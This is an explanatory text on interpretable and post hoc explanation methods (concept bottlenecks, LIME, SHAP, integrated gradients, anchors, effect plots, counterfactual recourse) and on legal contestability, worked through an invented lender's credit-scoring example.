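In an X-ray, the features are pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel explains nothing. A concept bottleneck model therefore predicts in two stages. A neural network first predicts a short list of concepts that people have named, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs or a narrowed joint. A simple second model then grades the arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees a bone spur that the network missed can correct the entry and get a new grade at once.

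Only the second stage is readable. The network that finds bone spurs is still a black box, though a doctor can check its answers against the image. Developers also need people to label the concepts in many training images, which is expensive when the labellers are radiologists.

The concepts can also leak other information. The network usually passes the second model a number between 0 and 1 for each concept. Suppose it gives bone spurs 0.91 on X-rays from one hospital and 0.97 on those from another. A doctor would read both as meaning that bone spurs are present. But the second model can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, and if one hospital treats sicker patients, the model may grade those patients' knees as worse. The explanation would mention only bone spurs, even though the grade also depended on the hospital.

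Training the two stages together makes this more likely, because the network can make the final grade more accurate by packing extra information into the decimals. To reduce the risk, developers can train the stages separately or pass on only a yes or no for each concept. If accuracy then drops sharply, the decimals were probably carrying something besides the concepts, although rounding also discards real uncertainty about faint bone spurs. These fixes can also reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the second model can no longer make up for what is missing.

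Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes a similar division for text. He argues that many fields no longer have Rudin's choice between a readable model and a black box, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. In his design, a language model extracts facts from documents, and a readable network of probabilities, which experts have specified in advance, draws the conclusion. He reports no test results and acknowledges that turning loose language into exact facts is the least certain step. For the loan, a language model would read the payslips and the formula would still make the decision.

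### When a readable model is unreadable

A model can meet every technical standard of interpretability and still be incomprehensible to the applicant. Billa and colleagues judge readability by size, such as the number of branches in a tree, because people's understanding is hard to compare across different kinds of model. An EBM with 40 curves and 20 two-feature terms may suit the lender's analyst, but the applicant would need help understanding it. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether people make better use of readable models.

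A short model can also be hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. Suppose the lender added a "financial stability index" that it bought from a data company, and subtracted three points from the score for each unit of the index. The applicant could still calculate her score exactly. But if her index was 4, she could not tell what that number measured, whether it was right or how to change it.

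The lender can prevent this when it chooses its features. It should be able to name each feature in ordinary words and explain why it bears on repayment and why the law allows its use. The applicant should be able to check it against her own papers. Income, debt and missed payments would meet these requirements, but the index would not. The lender might find that two or three of the index's ingredients meet them and predict just as well. If dropping an obscure feature reduces accuracy, the lender can measure the loss as it would for a simpler model.

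### Working back from the law

Even a system with a readable model cannot fully explain a decision if it never stored details such as the date of a debt figure or the name of the reviewer. In *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024) therefore start with the legal duties and design the system to meet them. They add a "legal engineer" to the project, who works between the compliance staff and the programmers to turn those duties into precise requirements.

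The method has three phases. A legal engineer first works out what each law or company policy requires the organisation to explain, and classifies each explanation along nine dimensions covering matters such as timing, form and content. Data engineers then link each requirement to entries in an audit trail and build a program that drafts explanations from those entries. Finally, the people who will use the explanations judge whether they are suitable.

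For the invented lender, the result of the first phase might look like this:

| Duty | What the applicant receives | What the system must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the logic of the assessment | Her sum and the threshold | Every term, with the formula version |
| Explain the effect on the decision | "With a debt of 5 you would have passed" | A way to rerun the formula with one figure changed |
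| Give access to her data | Her figures, with their sources and dates | A source and a date for each input |
| Offer a human review | The reviewer's decision and reasons | An entry for each step the reviewer took |

Writing this table before any code exists takes little work. If the lender discovers the need for the third row only after 50,000 decisions, it may be unable to recover where old figures came from. The table may also rule out some models. If a supplier's product cannot provide its terms or rerun an old case, the lender learns this before signing the contract.

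Tsakalakis and colleagues tried their typology in two small pilot studies, on loan applications and school places. These show that the method can work, but not that it saves money or satisfies a court. The researchers deliberately avoid generative AI for writing the explanations, and they intend the program's drafts to support the responsible staff, who may need to refine them. Their approach also covers whole procedures, including steps people carry out, so it suits laws that apply to decisions a machine only influences.

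### Recording each decision

The record of inputs, formula version and threshold that the lender keeps for each decision also has to survive corrections. Suppose the credit bureau had overstated the applicant's debt and she really owed 5. After she complained, her record might read:

| Date | Step | Debt | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Formula 2.1 runs, using the bureau's debt figure of 1 March | 12 | 46 | Refused |
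| 20 March | Officer corrects the debt after seeing a letter from her bank, and reruns formula 2.1 | 5 | 60 | Approved |

The officer adds a line without changing the first one. If she overwrote the 12, the file would seem to show that the formula had refused someone with a score of 60, and nobody could trace the bureau's mistake or look for other applicants it had affected.

The record should describe the human steps in as much detail as the calculation. It should include the information the officer had, what she changed and why, and whether she saw the score before forming a view. Over time, these entries also provide evidence about the procedure. If officers reviewed 2,000 refusals and never reversed one, a regulator could reasonably ask whether they were really reviewing the cases.

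A version number is useful only if the lender keeps the version itself. The lender should store both the formula and the steps that prepare the data, since a change in how the system converts monthly pay into yearly income can alter a score even if the formula stays the same. With a black-box model, the lender should likewise store the model and its data preparation steps, and also record the surrounding software, because a software update can change the model's outputs.

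The lender can test its records each month by recalculating a hundred old decisions from the stored material alone. If the applicant's file from 3 March no longer produces 46, something is missing from the record, and the lender can fix the gap before a court asks for the file.

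## Explaining a black-box model after the fact

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a model from a software company. Its staff can enter an application and read off a score, but they can't see how the model works. Inside, it is the old formula with one addition, a joint penalty of 12 points for anyone who owes more than 10 and has missed a payment:

Score = 50 + income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments − joint penalty

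The applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, now scores 34 instead of 46. A real black box may contain thousands of such combinations. This one contains only one, which the reader knows about and the lender doesn't, so the reader can check what each post hoc method would show the lender.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a method for finding which features most affect a model's output around one particular case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoning that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to a single input.

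The method first divides the input into components that people can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input by removing components at random, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple model, normally a weighted sum of a few components, to the outputs. Copies that resemble the original count for more, so the fit makes this total as small as possible:

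Total = sum over all copies of closeness × (black box's output − simple model's output)²

Closeness = e^(−distance² / width²)

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. The analyst decides what counts as a component, how many copies to make, how to measure distance, how wide the neighbourhood is and how many components the explanation may contain. In their simulated tests, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies and ten components.

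The width matters a great deal to the applicant. Suppose the lender varies only her debt. If it tries debts of 11, 12 and 13 thousand euros, the scores are 36, 34 and 32, and the fitted line falls by two points for each extra thousand. If it tries 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 thousand with equal weight, the line is steeper, at 3.8 points per thousand, because some of the copies now avoid the joint penalty. Neither line shows that her score would jump by 16 points if she cut her debt from 12 to 10 thousand. The steeper line also puts her present score at 38.8 instead of 34.

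Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that a straight line may fit badly even close to the case, and suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user. They also tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features per case, so that they knew which features it should find. LIME found over 90 percent of them. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features, but it doesn't show that the weights are right.

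### SHAP

SHAP assigns each feature a share of the difference between the model's output for one person and its output for a reference person or group. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players. Each player's share is the average change in the team's total when that player joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

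Take a reference person with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and no missed payments, who scores 74. The applicant scores 40 points less. To divide up those 40 points, the lender starts with the reference person's application, switches one feature after another to the applicant's value, and notes how the score changes. Switching the income costs 10 points at any stage. With debt and the missed payment, the order matters, because whichever of them changes later also sets off the joint penalty. Three features can change in six orders:

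| | Debt changes before the missed payment (three orders) | Missed payment changes before debt (three orders) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Debt | −8 | −20 | −14 |
| Missed payment | −22 | −10 | −16 |
| Total | −40 | −40 | −40 |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

Value of feature i = sum over all groups S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

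Here n is the number of features and S is any group of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. For the missed payment there are four such groups. Adding the missed payment changes the score by −10 in the two groups without debt and by −22 in the two with debt. Each pair has a combined weight of one half, so the weighted average is −16.

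Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up exactly to the output, a feature missing from the input must get nothing, and a feature's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual settings can break the first condition, as with the 38.8. But if the analyst replaces LIME's closeness weights with a particular set of weights, the fitted model produces Shapley values.

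Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added. Three features form eight groups, but twenty form more than a million, so analysts usually calculate only a sample of them. Choosing a smaller sample makes the values less precise.

### Choosing the reference data

No theorem settles whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose the reference person still has an income of 40 and debt of 8 but has also missed a payment, and so scores 64. The applicant's values become −10 for income, −20 for debt and 0 for the missed payment. Debt now lowers her score the most, whereas the missed payment did in the first comparison. If the lender uses both people as background data, SHAP averages the two results and gives −10, −17 and −8.

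The choice of comparison group changes explanations of real data too. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains why a model gave one penguin a low probability of being female. Body weight was the main reason when the penguin was compared only with its own species, but not when it was compared with all the penguins in the data. The lender therefore has to choose and disclose a comparison group, just as it does when it ranks reasons for a refusal letter.

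Background data can also create unrealistic people, because the usual way to leave a feature out is to fill in a value from somebody else's record. If the lender's model also used age and years in work, the procedure could create a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience, and the model's output for this impossible person would affect the explanation. Analysts can draw only realistic combinations instead, but according to the textbook chapter, the results may then break another fairness condition, that two features with equal effects get equal shares. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that such mathematical problems arise whenever people use Shapley values to measure importance.

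### Why 16 points become 22

Without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 22 points more, though she will naturally take "missed payment: −16" to mean 16 more. With a clean record, an income of 30 and a debt of 12, her score would be 56, because both the ordinary ten-point penalty and the joint penalty would disappear. SHAP had split the joint penalty equally, with six points for the missed payment and six for debt. Similarly, cutting her debt to the reference person's 8 would add 20 points, though SHAP attributed only 14 to debt.

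SHAP worked correctly here. It divided 40 points among three features, so the shares have to add up to 40. The gains from changing each feature alone are 10, 20 and 22, which add up to 52 because they count the joint penalty twice. *Shapley Values* warns that the values "are not counterfactuals" and can't be used to say how much a score would rise if someone earned more.

A second model shows how much the values leave open:

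Score = 62 + income − 3.5 × debt − 16 × missed payments

This model has no joint penalty. Like the lender's real model, it gives the applicant 34 and the first reference person 74, and her SHAP values are again −10, −14 and −16. But if she reduced her debt to 5, the real model would give her 60 and approve the loan, while this one would give her 58.5 and refuse it. Anyone who had only her score and SHAP values couldn't tell which model the lender was using.

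In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem is general. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases. SHAP values for one case are not informative if people know only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, but they become informative if people also know that the tree is shallow. A lender could therefore make its SHAP values more useful by disclosing something about the model's structure, such as a guarantee that no more than two features interact.

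### Gradients and heat maps

A neural network that reads images may have tens of thousands of inputs, one or more for each pixel, so testing combinations of them is slow. If the analyst has access to the network's internals, computing gradients is much faster. A gradient shows how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly.

Gradients can miss a feature altogether. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this with integrated gradients. Their method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and averages the gradients along the way:

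Share of input i = (its value − its baseline value) × average gradient for i along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a share of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

The analyst chooses the baseline and the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the shares within 5 percent of the difference between the two outputs, and they advise checking that the two match. This check would fail on the lender's model. Between the first reference person and the applicant, the shares would be −10, −8 and −10, and their total of −28 would leave out the joint penalty, which is applied in a sudden jump that has no gradient. The method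 suits neural networks, whose outputs normally change without jumps, better than models built from decision trees.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different results even when both work properly. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, 10,000 euros based on income and 30,000 based on savings. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give income all the credit for the 10,000 offered, because the income limit determines the offer. Shapley values split the credit equally between income and savings. Sundararajan and colleagues present the same case in abstract form and call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

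Grad-CAM produces a heat map showing which regions of an image supported a particular label. Many image networks contain layers of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to a visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each map affects the score for the chosen label, adds the maps together using those strengths as weights, and discards the negative values (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, *Grad-CAM*, 2016). It then enlarges the result, often a grid of only 14 by 14 squares, to the size of the image.

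The analyst chooses the label and the layer. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the labels "cat" and "dog" produce different maps, which helps show what evidence the network had for each. But the maps are coarse and show only the location of the evidence. If a map highlights a woman's head, a person still has to guess whether the network used her face, her hair or a cap.

### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule that almost determines the model's decision by itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed the method in *Anchors* partly because users of LIME couldn't tell which other cases an explanation applied to. A rule's precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fit it.

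The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It tests each candidate by keeping the conditions fixed, filling in the other features from the data and running the model. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach the required precision. The analyst sets the required precision (95 percent in Ribeiro and colleagues' work), the certainty the tests must reach and the number of candidates to keep.

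For the applicant, the search might return "debt above 10 and a missed payment: refused". The lender's model approves some people who fit this rule, but only if their income is above 52. If 4 percent of the test cases have such an income, the precision is 96 percent and the rule passes. If 8 percent do, the search has to add "income of 52 or less", which makes the rule exact but narrower. Either way, meeting the rule's conditions is enough for a refusal, but not meeting them isn't necessarily enough for approval. The applicant would still be refused, with 56 points, if she had never missed a payment.

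In one study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course saw explanations and then predicted a model's output for new people. On income data, all the predictions they made after seeing one anchor were right, compared with 68 percent after one LIME explanation. With the anchor, they also judged better when not to predict, and made predictions for 43 percent of cases instead of 89 percent. But after two explanations on the same data, 87 percent of predictions were right with anchors and 90 percent with LIME.

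Anchors work badly for borderline cases. In one example, where the model put the probability of a high income at 57 percent, the rule needed nine conditions and applied to hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous features such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

### Effects across all applicants

Global effect plots show how a model's output changes across the whole range of one feature. The oldest common type is the partial dependence plot. To find its value for a debt of 12, the analyst sets everyone's debt in the data to 12, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the model's scores.

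The average effect shown in the plot can differ from the effect on every individual applicant. If half of the lender's applicants have missed a payment, and raising debt from 8 to 12 lowers the score by 8 points for people with clean records and by 20 for the others, the plot shows a fall of 14. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) gives a more extreme example, in which a feature raises the output for half of the cases and lowers it for the rest, so the plot is nearly flat. The paper proposes drawing a separate line for each case, known as an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. For the lender, these lines would fall into two groups, one with a sudden drop just above a debt of 10 and one without. An analyst who coloured the lines by payment record would discover the joint penalty.

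Both types of plot can require the model to score unrealistic people, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous debt. Apley (2016) points out in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that flexible models can't be expected to give sensible scores so far from their data. Averaging the scores of people who really have a debt of 12 wouldn't solve the problem, because those people may also have missed more payments, and the plot would mix the two effects.

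Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals and, for each interval, uses only the people whose values fall within it. The model scores each person twice, with the feature set to the lower end of the interval and then to the upper end, leaving everything else unchanged. The analyst averages the differences between the two scores within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right. The main setting is the number of intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a study of readable prediction rules, used 20, with boundaries set so that each interval holds a similar number of people.

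Suppose that 80 percent of the lender's applicants with debts near 10 have missed a payment, compared with half of all applicants. A partial dependence plot would show the joint penalty as a drop of 6 points, and an ALE plot would show it as a drop of 9.6. The ALE figure is the better guide for applicants who actually have debts near 10. Measures that reduce each feature's overall importance to a single number can also either ignore correlations between features or account for them, and according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), the two kinds often give drastically different results.

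### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to determine which methods suit which legal duty. They scored ten post hoc methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, where 5 means that a method fully has the property. SHAP and LIME received these scores:

| Property | SHAP | LIME |
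|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that influenced the output | 5 | 2 |
| Leaves out no feature that influenced it | 5 | 2 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 3 | 2 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 4 | 1 |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | 4 | 1 |
| Uses few features | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a fine level of detail | 3 | 2 |

They then judged which properties each part of the Act requires and weighted the scores accordingly. They left out methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as global plots where the law requires an explanation of one decision. SHAP ranked first for all three sets of duties. RuleSHAP, which also did well, uses SHAP values to learn if-then rules that approximate the model.

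| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence, 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence, 0.70 |

The property scores are judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT-4o drafted them from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers then reviewed the draft against the literature and changed every score. Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study and do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's two top scores also assume exact values, which lenders can rarely calculate when their models use many features.

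The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking held, but they did not vary the property scores in the same way, and much of the Article 86 ranking depends on those scores. By the study's formula, RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE tie at 0.67. If Anchors had received 4 instead of 5 for using few features, it would have dropped from second place to fifth. SHAP's lead and LIME's last place, at 0.40, are less sensitive to such changes.

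A more basic problem is that none of the seven properties concerns whether the affected person can use the explanation. SHAP ranks first for Article 86 even though the applicant could easily misread her −16. The ranking is more useful to a developer choosing tools than to a lender deciding what to put in a letter. Sovrano and colleagues partly accept this, since they suggest using SHAP as the underlying evidence and presenting simpler rules or examples to people who need them.

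### What speaks for post hoc methods

LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the effect plots need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a lender can use them on a model it bought and compare models of different types in the same way. They also leave the model unchanged, so it stays as accurate as before. Grad-CAM does too, whereas its predecessor required developers to rebuild part of the network, which raised the error rate in naming images from 30.4 to 33.4 percent in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. Leaving the model unchanged is most useful for images and text, since a readable model may do nearly as well on tables like the lender's.

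The best evidence for these methods comes from developers looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it was using words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The program was only 57 percent accurate on websites about the two subjects. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained programs did much better on the websites.

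In another test, the researchers deliberately built a bad model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The students had all studied machine learning and the fault was easy to see in a picture, so the result may not apply to subtler faults or other users.

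Selvaraju and colleagues used heat maps to find a fault they hadn't planted in their network for telling doctors from nurses. The network did well on pictures from the search engine that had supplied its training data, but its accuracy fell to 82 percent on other pictures. The heat maps suggested that it was looking at faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses without increasing the number of pictures, and accuracy rose to 90 percent.

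In that case, the heat maps only had to suggest where to look. The researchers could count the men and women in the pictures, retrain the network and see whether it improved. Günther and colleagues therefore consider uninformative explanations a smaller problem in debugging than in legal settings, where the recipient expects to rely on them. The applicant can't retrain the lender's model to check her reading of "missed payment: −16", but the lender can enter her application again without the missed payment and tell her that the score rises to 56.

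## Helping people change or contest the outcome

People who seek recourse accept the refusal, so they need different information from people who contest it. A counterfactual explanation such as "with a debt of 5 you would have passed" is a natural starting point for recourse, but contesting a decision usually takes more information.

### Finding the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different decision. To find it, they search for new data that make this total as small as possible:

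Total = λ × (score for the new data − target score)² + distance between the new data and the person's own

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes missing the target score, and the search repeats with larger values of λ until the score is close enough. Suppose the lender varies only the applicant's debt in its old formula and counts every 4,000 euros of change as one unit of distance. With λ at 0.01, the search settles on a debt of about 8,100 euros, which scores 53.8. With λ at 1, it settles on about 5,030 euros, which scores 59.9. The lender can then round the debt down to 5,000 euros and check that the score is 60.

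To compare changes in different features, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. If that figure is 10 for income and 4 for debt, the applicant's options look like this:

| Change | Distance | Old formula | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt from 12 to 5 | 1.75 | 60 | 60 |
| Income from 30 to 44 | 1.4 | 60 | 48 |
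| Income from 30 to 56 | 2.6 | 72 | 60 |
| Debt to 10 and income to 40 | 1.5 | 60 | 60 |

The debt target is the same under both models because a debt of 5 avoids the black box's joint penalty. If only her income changes, it has to rise much further under the black box, because she would still owe more than 10 and have a missed payment, so the penalty would still apply. If the lender considers only changes that keep her payment record as it is, the nearest approval is an income of 44 under the old formula and the mixed change under the black box. But if debts varied twice as much among applicants, cutting the debt to 5 would have a distance of only 0.875 and would be the nearest option under both models. So the lender's choice of distance measure partly determines what it tells her.

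Wachter and colleagues use an optimiser designed for training neural networks, which doesn't suit a model whose output jumps suddenly. The lender could instead test every combination of debts from €0 to €12,000 and incomes from €30,000 to €60,000 in steps of €1,000, which takes 403 trial applications. Whichever method it uses, the lender has to rule out impossible values. In a test on law student data, one of Wachter and colleagues' early searches returned a grade average of −1.6.

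### From a target to usable advice

A possible value can still be useless as advice if the applicant can't reach it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) therefore considers only changes that the person can make. An applicant can't lower her age, and she can gain a doctorate but not lose one. She also can't undo her missed payment, but if the lender disregards such payments after three years, she could wait until then and would need to reduce her debt only to 10.

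For models that add up weighted features, Ustun and colleagues' software finds the easiest permitted change that would reverse a decision, or proves that none exists. Their test on data about 30,000 credit card customers showed that a model can be easy to read and still give some people no recourse. Adjusting a technical setting barely affected the models' accuracy but left some people with no way to obtain credit, because one feature recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults instead, a change developers can make before anyone applies.

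They measure the cost of a change by how far it moves someone in the ranking of all applicants. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature. In another test, they trained one model on everyone and another on everyone except people under 35. The typical refused young adult had to move 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. This is a good way to compare models, but percentiles measure how unusual a change is, not how hard it is for a particular person. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may be unable to raise her income from 30 to 56 but able to pay off 7,000 euros over two years.

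The lender should therefore offer several options and let the applicant choose. Ustun and colleagues call such a list a flipset. Someone has to check the list before the lender sends it, because one of their examples, for a 28-year-old, included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. They also warn that a shortened list can fail if the applicant unknowingly changes a feature it doesn't mention, so the lender should state what has to stay the same.

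Changing one feature can also change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a woman with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The lender approves her if her salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation holds her savings fixed, so she would need to earn $100,000. But if she saves 30 percent of any raise, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because her savings grow to $28,000.

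Side effects can also work against her. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 56 by taking a job that requires a car, and borrows 6,000 euros to buy one. Her debt is now 18 and she scores 48 points on the black box, so the lender refuses her again.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest action, taking into account its effects on other features, instead of the nearest set of values. Their method requires a complete and correct model of how the features affect one another, which a lender will rarely have. Wachter and colleagues consider it too difficult to require such models from every organisation. A practical compromise is to warn people about the obvious effects, such as new borrowing, and let them test a whole plan before they start.

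### Keeping the promise after the model changes

The applicant may need two years to pay off her debt, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model that is just as accurate. *ElliCE* (2026) describes a method for finding advice that holds across a set of models that perform almost equally well. Such advice is safer, but it can require more effort from people who would have succeeded with less.

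Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many will use tools that post trivial changes every day. Activity will then stop indicating skill, and the retrained model will no longer give it weight. Advising applicants to get a master's degree is safer because studying makes people better programmers.

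König and colleagues tested this on college admissions, with a model that predicted first-year grades. They retrained it on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed its advice. The acceptance rate then fell by nearly 80 percent among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice, but did not fall among those whose advice was meant to improve their real prospects. The drop was this large partly because the researchers deliberately made the superficial changes easier. Still, the same thing could happen to a lender whose applicants hide debts by borrowing from relatives. People with low recorded debts would then default more often in its data, so applicants who had really paid off their debts would benefit less from having done so.

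A third problem arises when there aren't enough loans or places for everyone who qualifies. Suppose the lender can make 400 loans and 400 people score 60 or more. If another 150 follow its advice and reach exactly 60, it must raise the threshold or draw lots, even though the model hasn't changed. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes predicting this effect and giving people higher targets. Individual targets got more people accepted but required more effort from them, while a common target often balanced acceptance and effort better at low to medium success rates. One version of the method selects who receives advice, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to explain every refusal.

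A promise from the lender may help an individual applicant more than a better algorithm would. The lender could commit in writing to approve the same loan if she reduces her debt to 5,000 euros within two years and her income and payment record are no worse, even if its new model would reject her. The lender would then bear the risk that its old model was wrong about her, which seems fair because she can't control when the lender retrains it. The promise needs an expiry date and a maximum loan amount, and the lender has to set aside enough money to keep it.

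### What makes a decision wrong

None of this helps an applicant who thinks she should have got the loan in the first place. Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the lender's own standards, so that she doesn't have to persuade the lender to adopt hers. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the lender cares about, whether she would repay. It is *epistemically correct* if it is the one her true features justify, given how often people with those features repay and how much risk the lender accepts.

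Suppose the lender wants at least an 80 percent chance of repayment. If 75 percent of people with the applicant's features repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid. If 85 percent repay, refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she would have defaulted. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that she should be able to contest a refusal if she would have repaid or if the refusal is epistemically incorrect. They also define a much weaker finding, that a decision is *somewhere contestable*, which requires only that the model make an epistemically incorrect decision about her or someone with similar features.

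They argue that common explanation methods can establish only this weaker finding, or less. In an example using German credit data, a model refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't improve anyone's chances, so the model has made a mistake. But the refusal could be right and the hypothetical approval wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues make this precise with an artificial case. Each person has a number between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone at 0.5 or above. A faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.2 but would approve her at 0.26, although her chance of repaying would be almost the same. She has found a real inconsistency, but the lender should refuse her in both cases because both numbers are below 0.5.

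LIME and Anchors can suggest that a model is flawed without showing that its decision about a particular applicant is wrong. LIME may show that a higher income lowers her score, which suggests that the model's estimates are off, and an anchor may conflict with a sound rule for approving people. In both cases, the decision about her can still be right. Even these limited conclusions hold only if she is right about how the model should behave. She may expect similar applicants to be treated alike, but a lender can reasonably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently even if they are otherwise similar.

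The credit example came from an overfitted model that was right in 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. Strange counterfactuals may be rarer in better models, but the logical point doesn't depend on how common they are.

### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender had a rival model that was just as accurate overall and used the same threshold of 60:

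Score = 60 + income − debt − 15 × missed payments

Under this model, the applicant scores 60 + 30 − 12 − 15 = 63, which is enough for approval. The lender can't defend the refusal by citing its own model's accuracy, because the rival model is equally accurate.

A single rival model that approves an applicant proves little, since someone determined enough could probably find one for almost anyone near the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the lender to draw its comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, from those its development process could have produced. Suppose 7 out of 20 such models approve her and 13 refuse her. If she deserves approval, 13 are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 7 are. Either way, at least 35 percent of the models are wrong.

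This lower bound cannot exceed 50 percent, and it would still be 35 percent if 13 models approved her and 7 refused. It shows that the decision is unreliable, but not which decision is right. That is a strong reason for a person to review the file, but a weaker reason to approve the loan automatically. The lender could reasonably decide in advance to give applicants the benefit of the doubt when most of the models approve them.

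Incorrect data are a stronger ground for contesting the decision. If the applicant proves that her debt is 5, the lender's own model gives her a score of 60, and the lender can hardly reject that result while relying on the model for everyone else. But the correction has to change the outcome. If her debt were actually 8, she would score 54 and still be refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting people see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

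The remaining ground for contesting a decision is evidence that the model never considered, such as an applicant's savings of 20,000 euros. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if models make the best possible use of their information, adding features can't increase the average number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes that the extra information is available for everyone, but in an appeal, people will submit only what helps them. An officer should therefore check the savings and ask about related facts, such as private loans. She also has to judge how much the savings matter, since the model can't score them.

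### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they hold them to a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review. By that standard, the strange result about borrowing 1,382 would be useful because a reviewer should want to know why it happened, even though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

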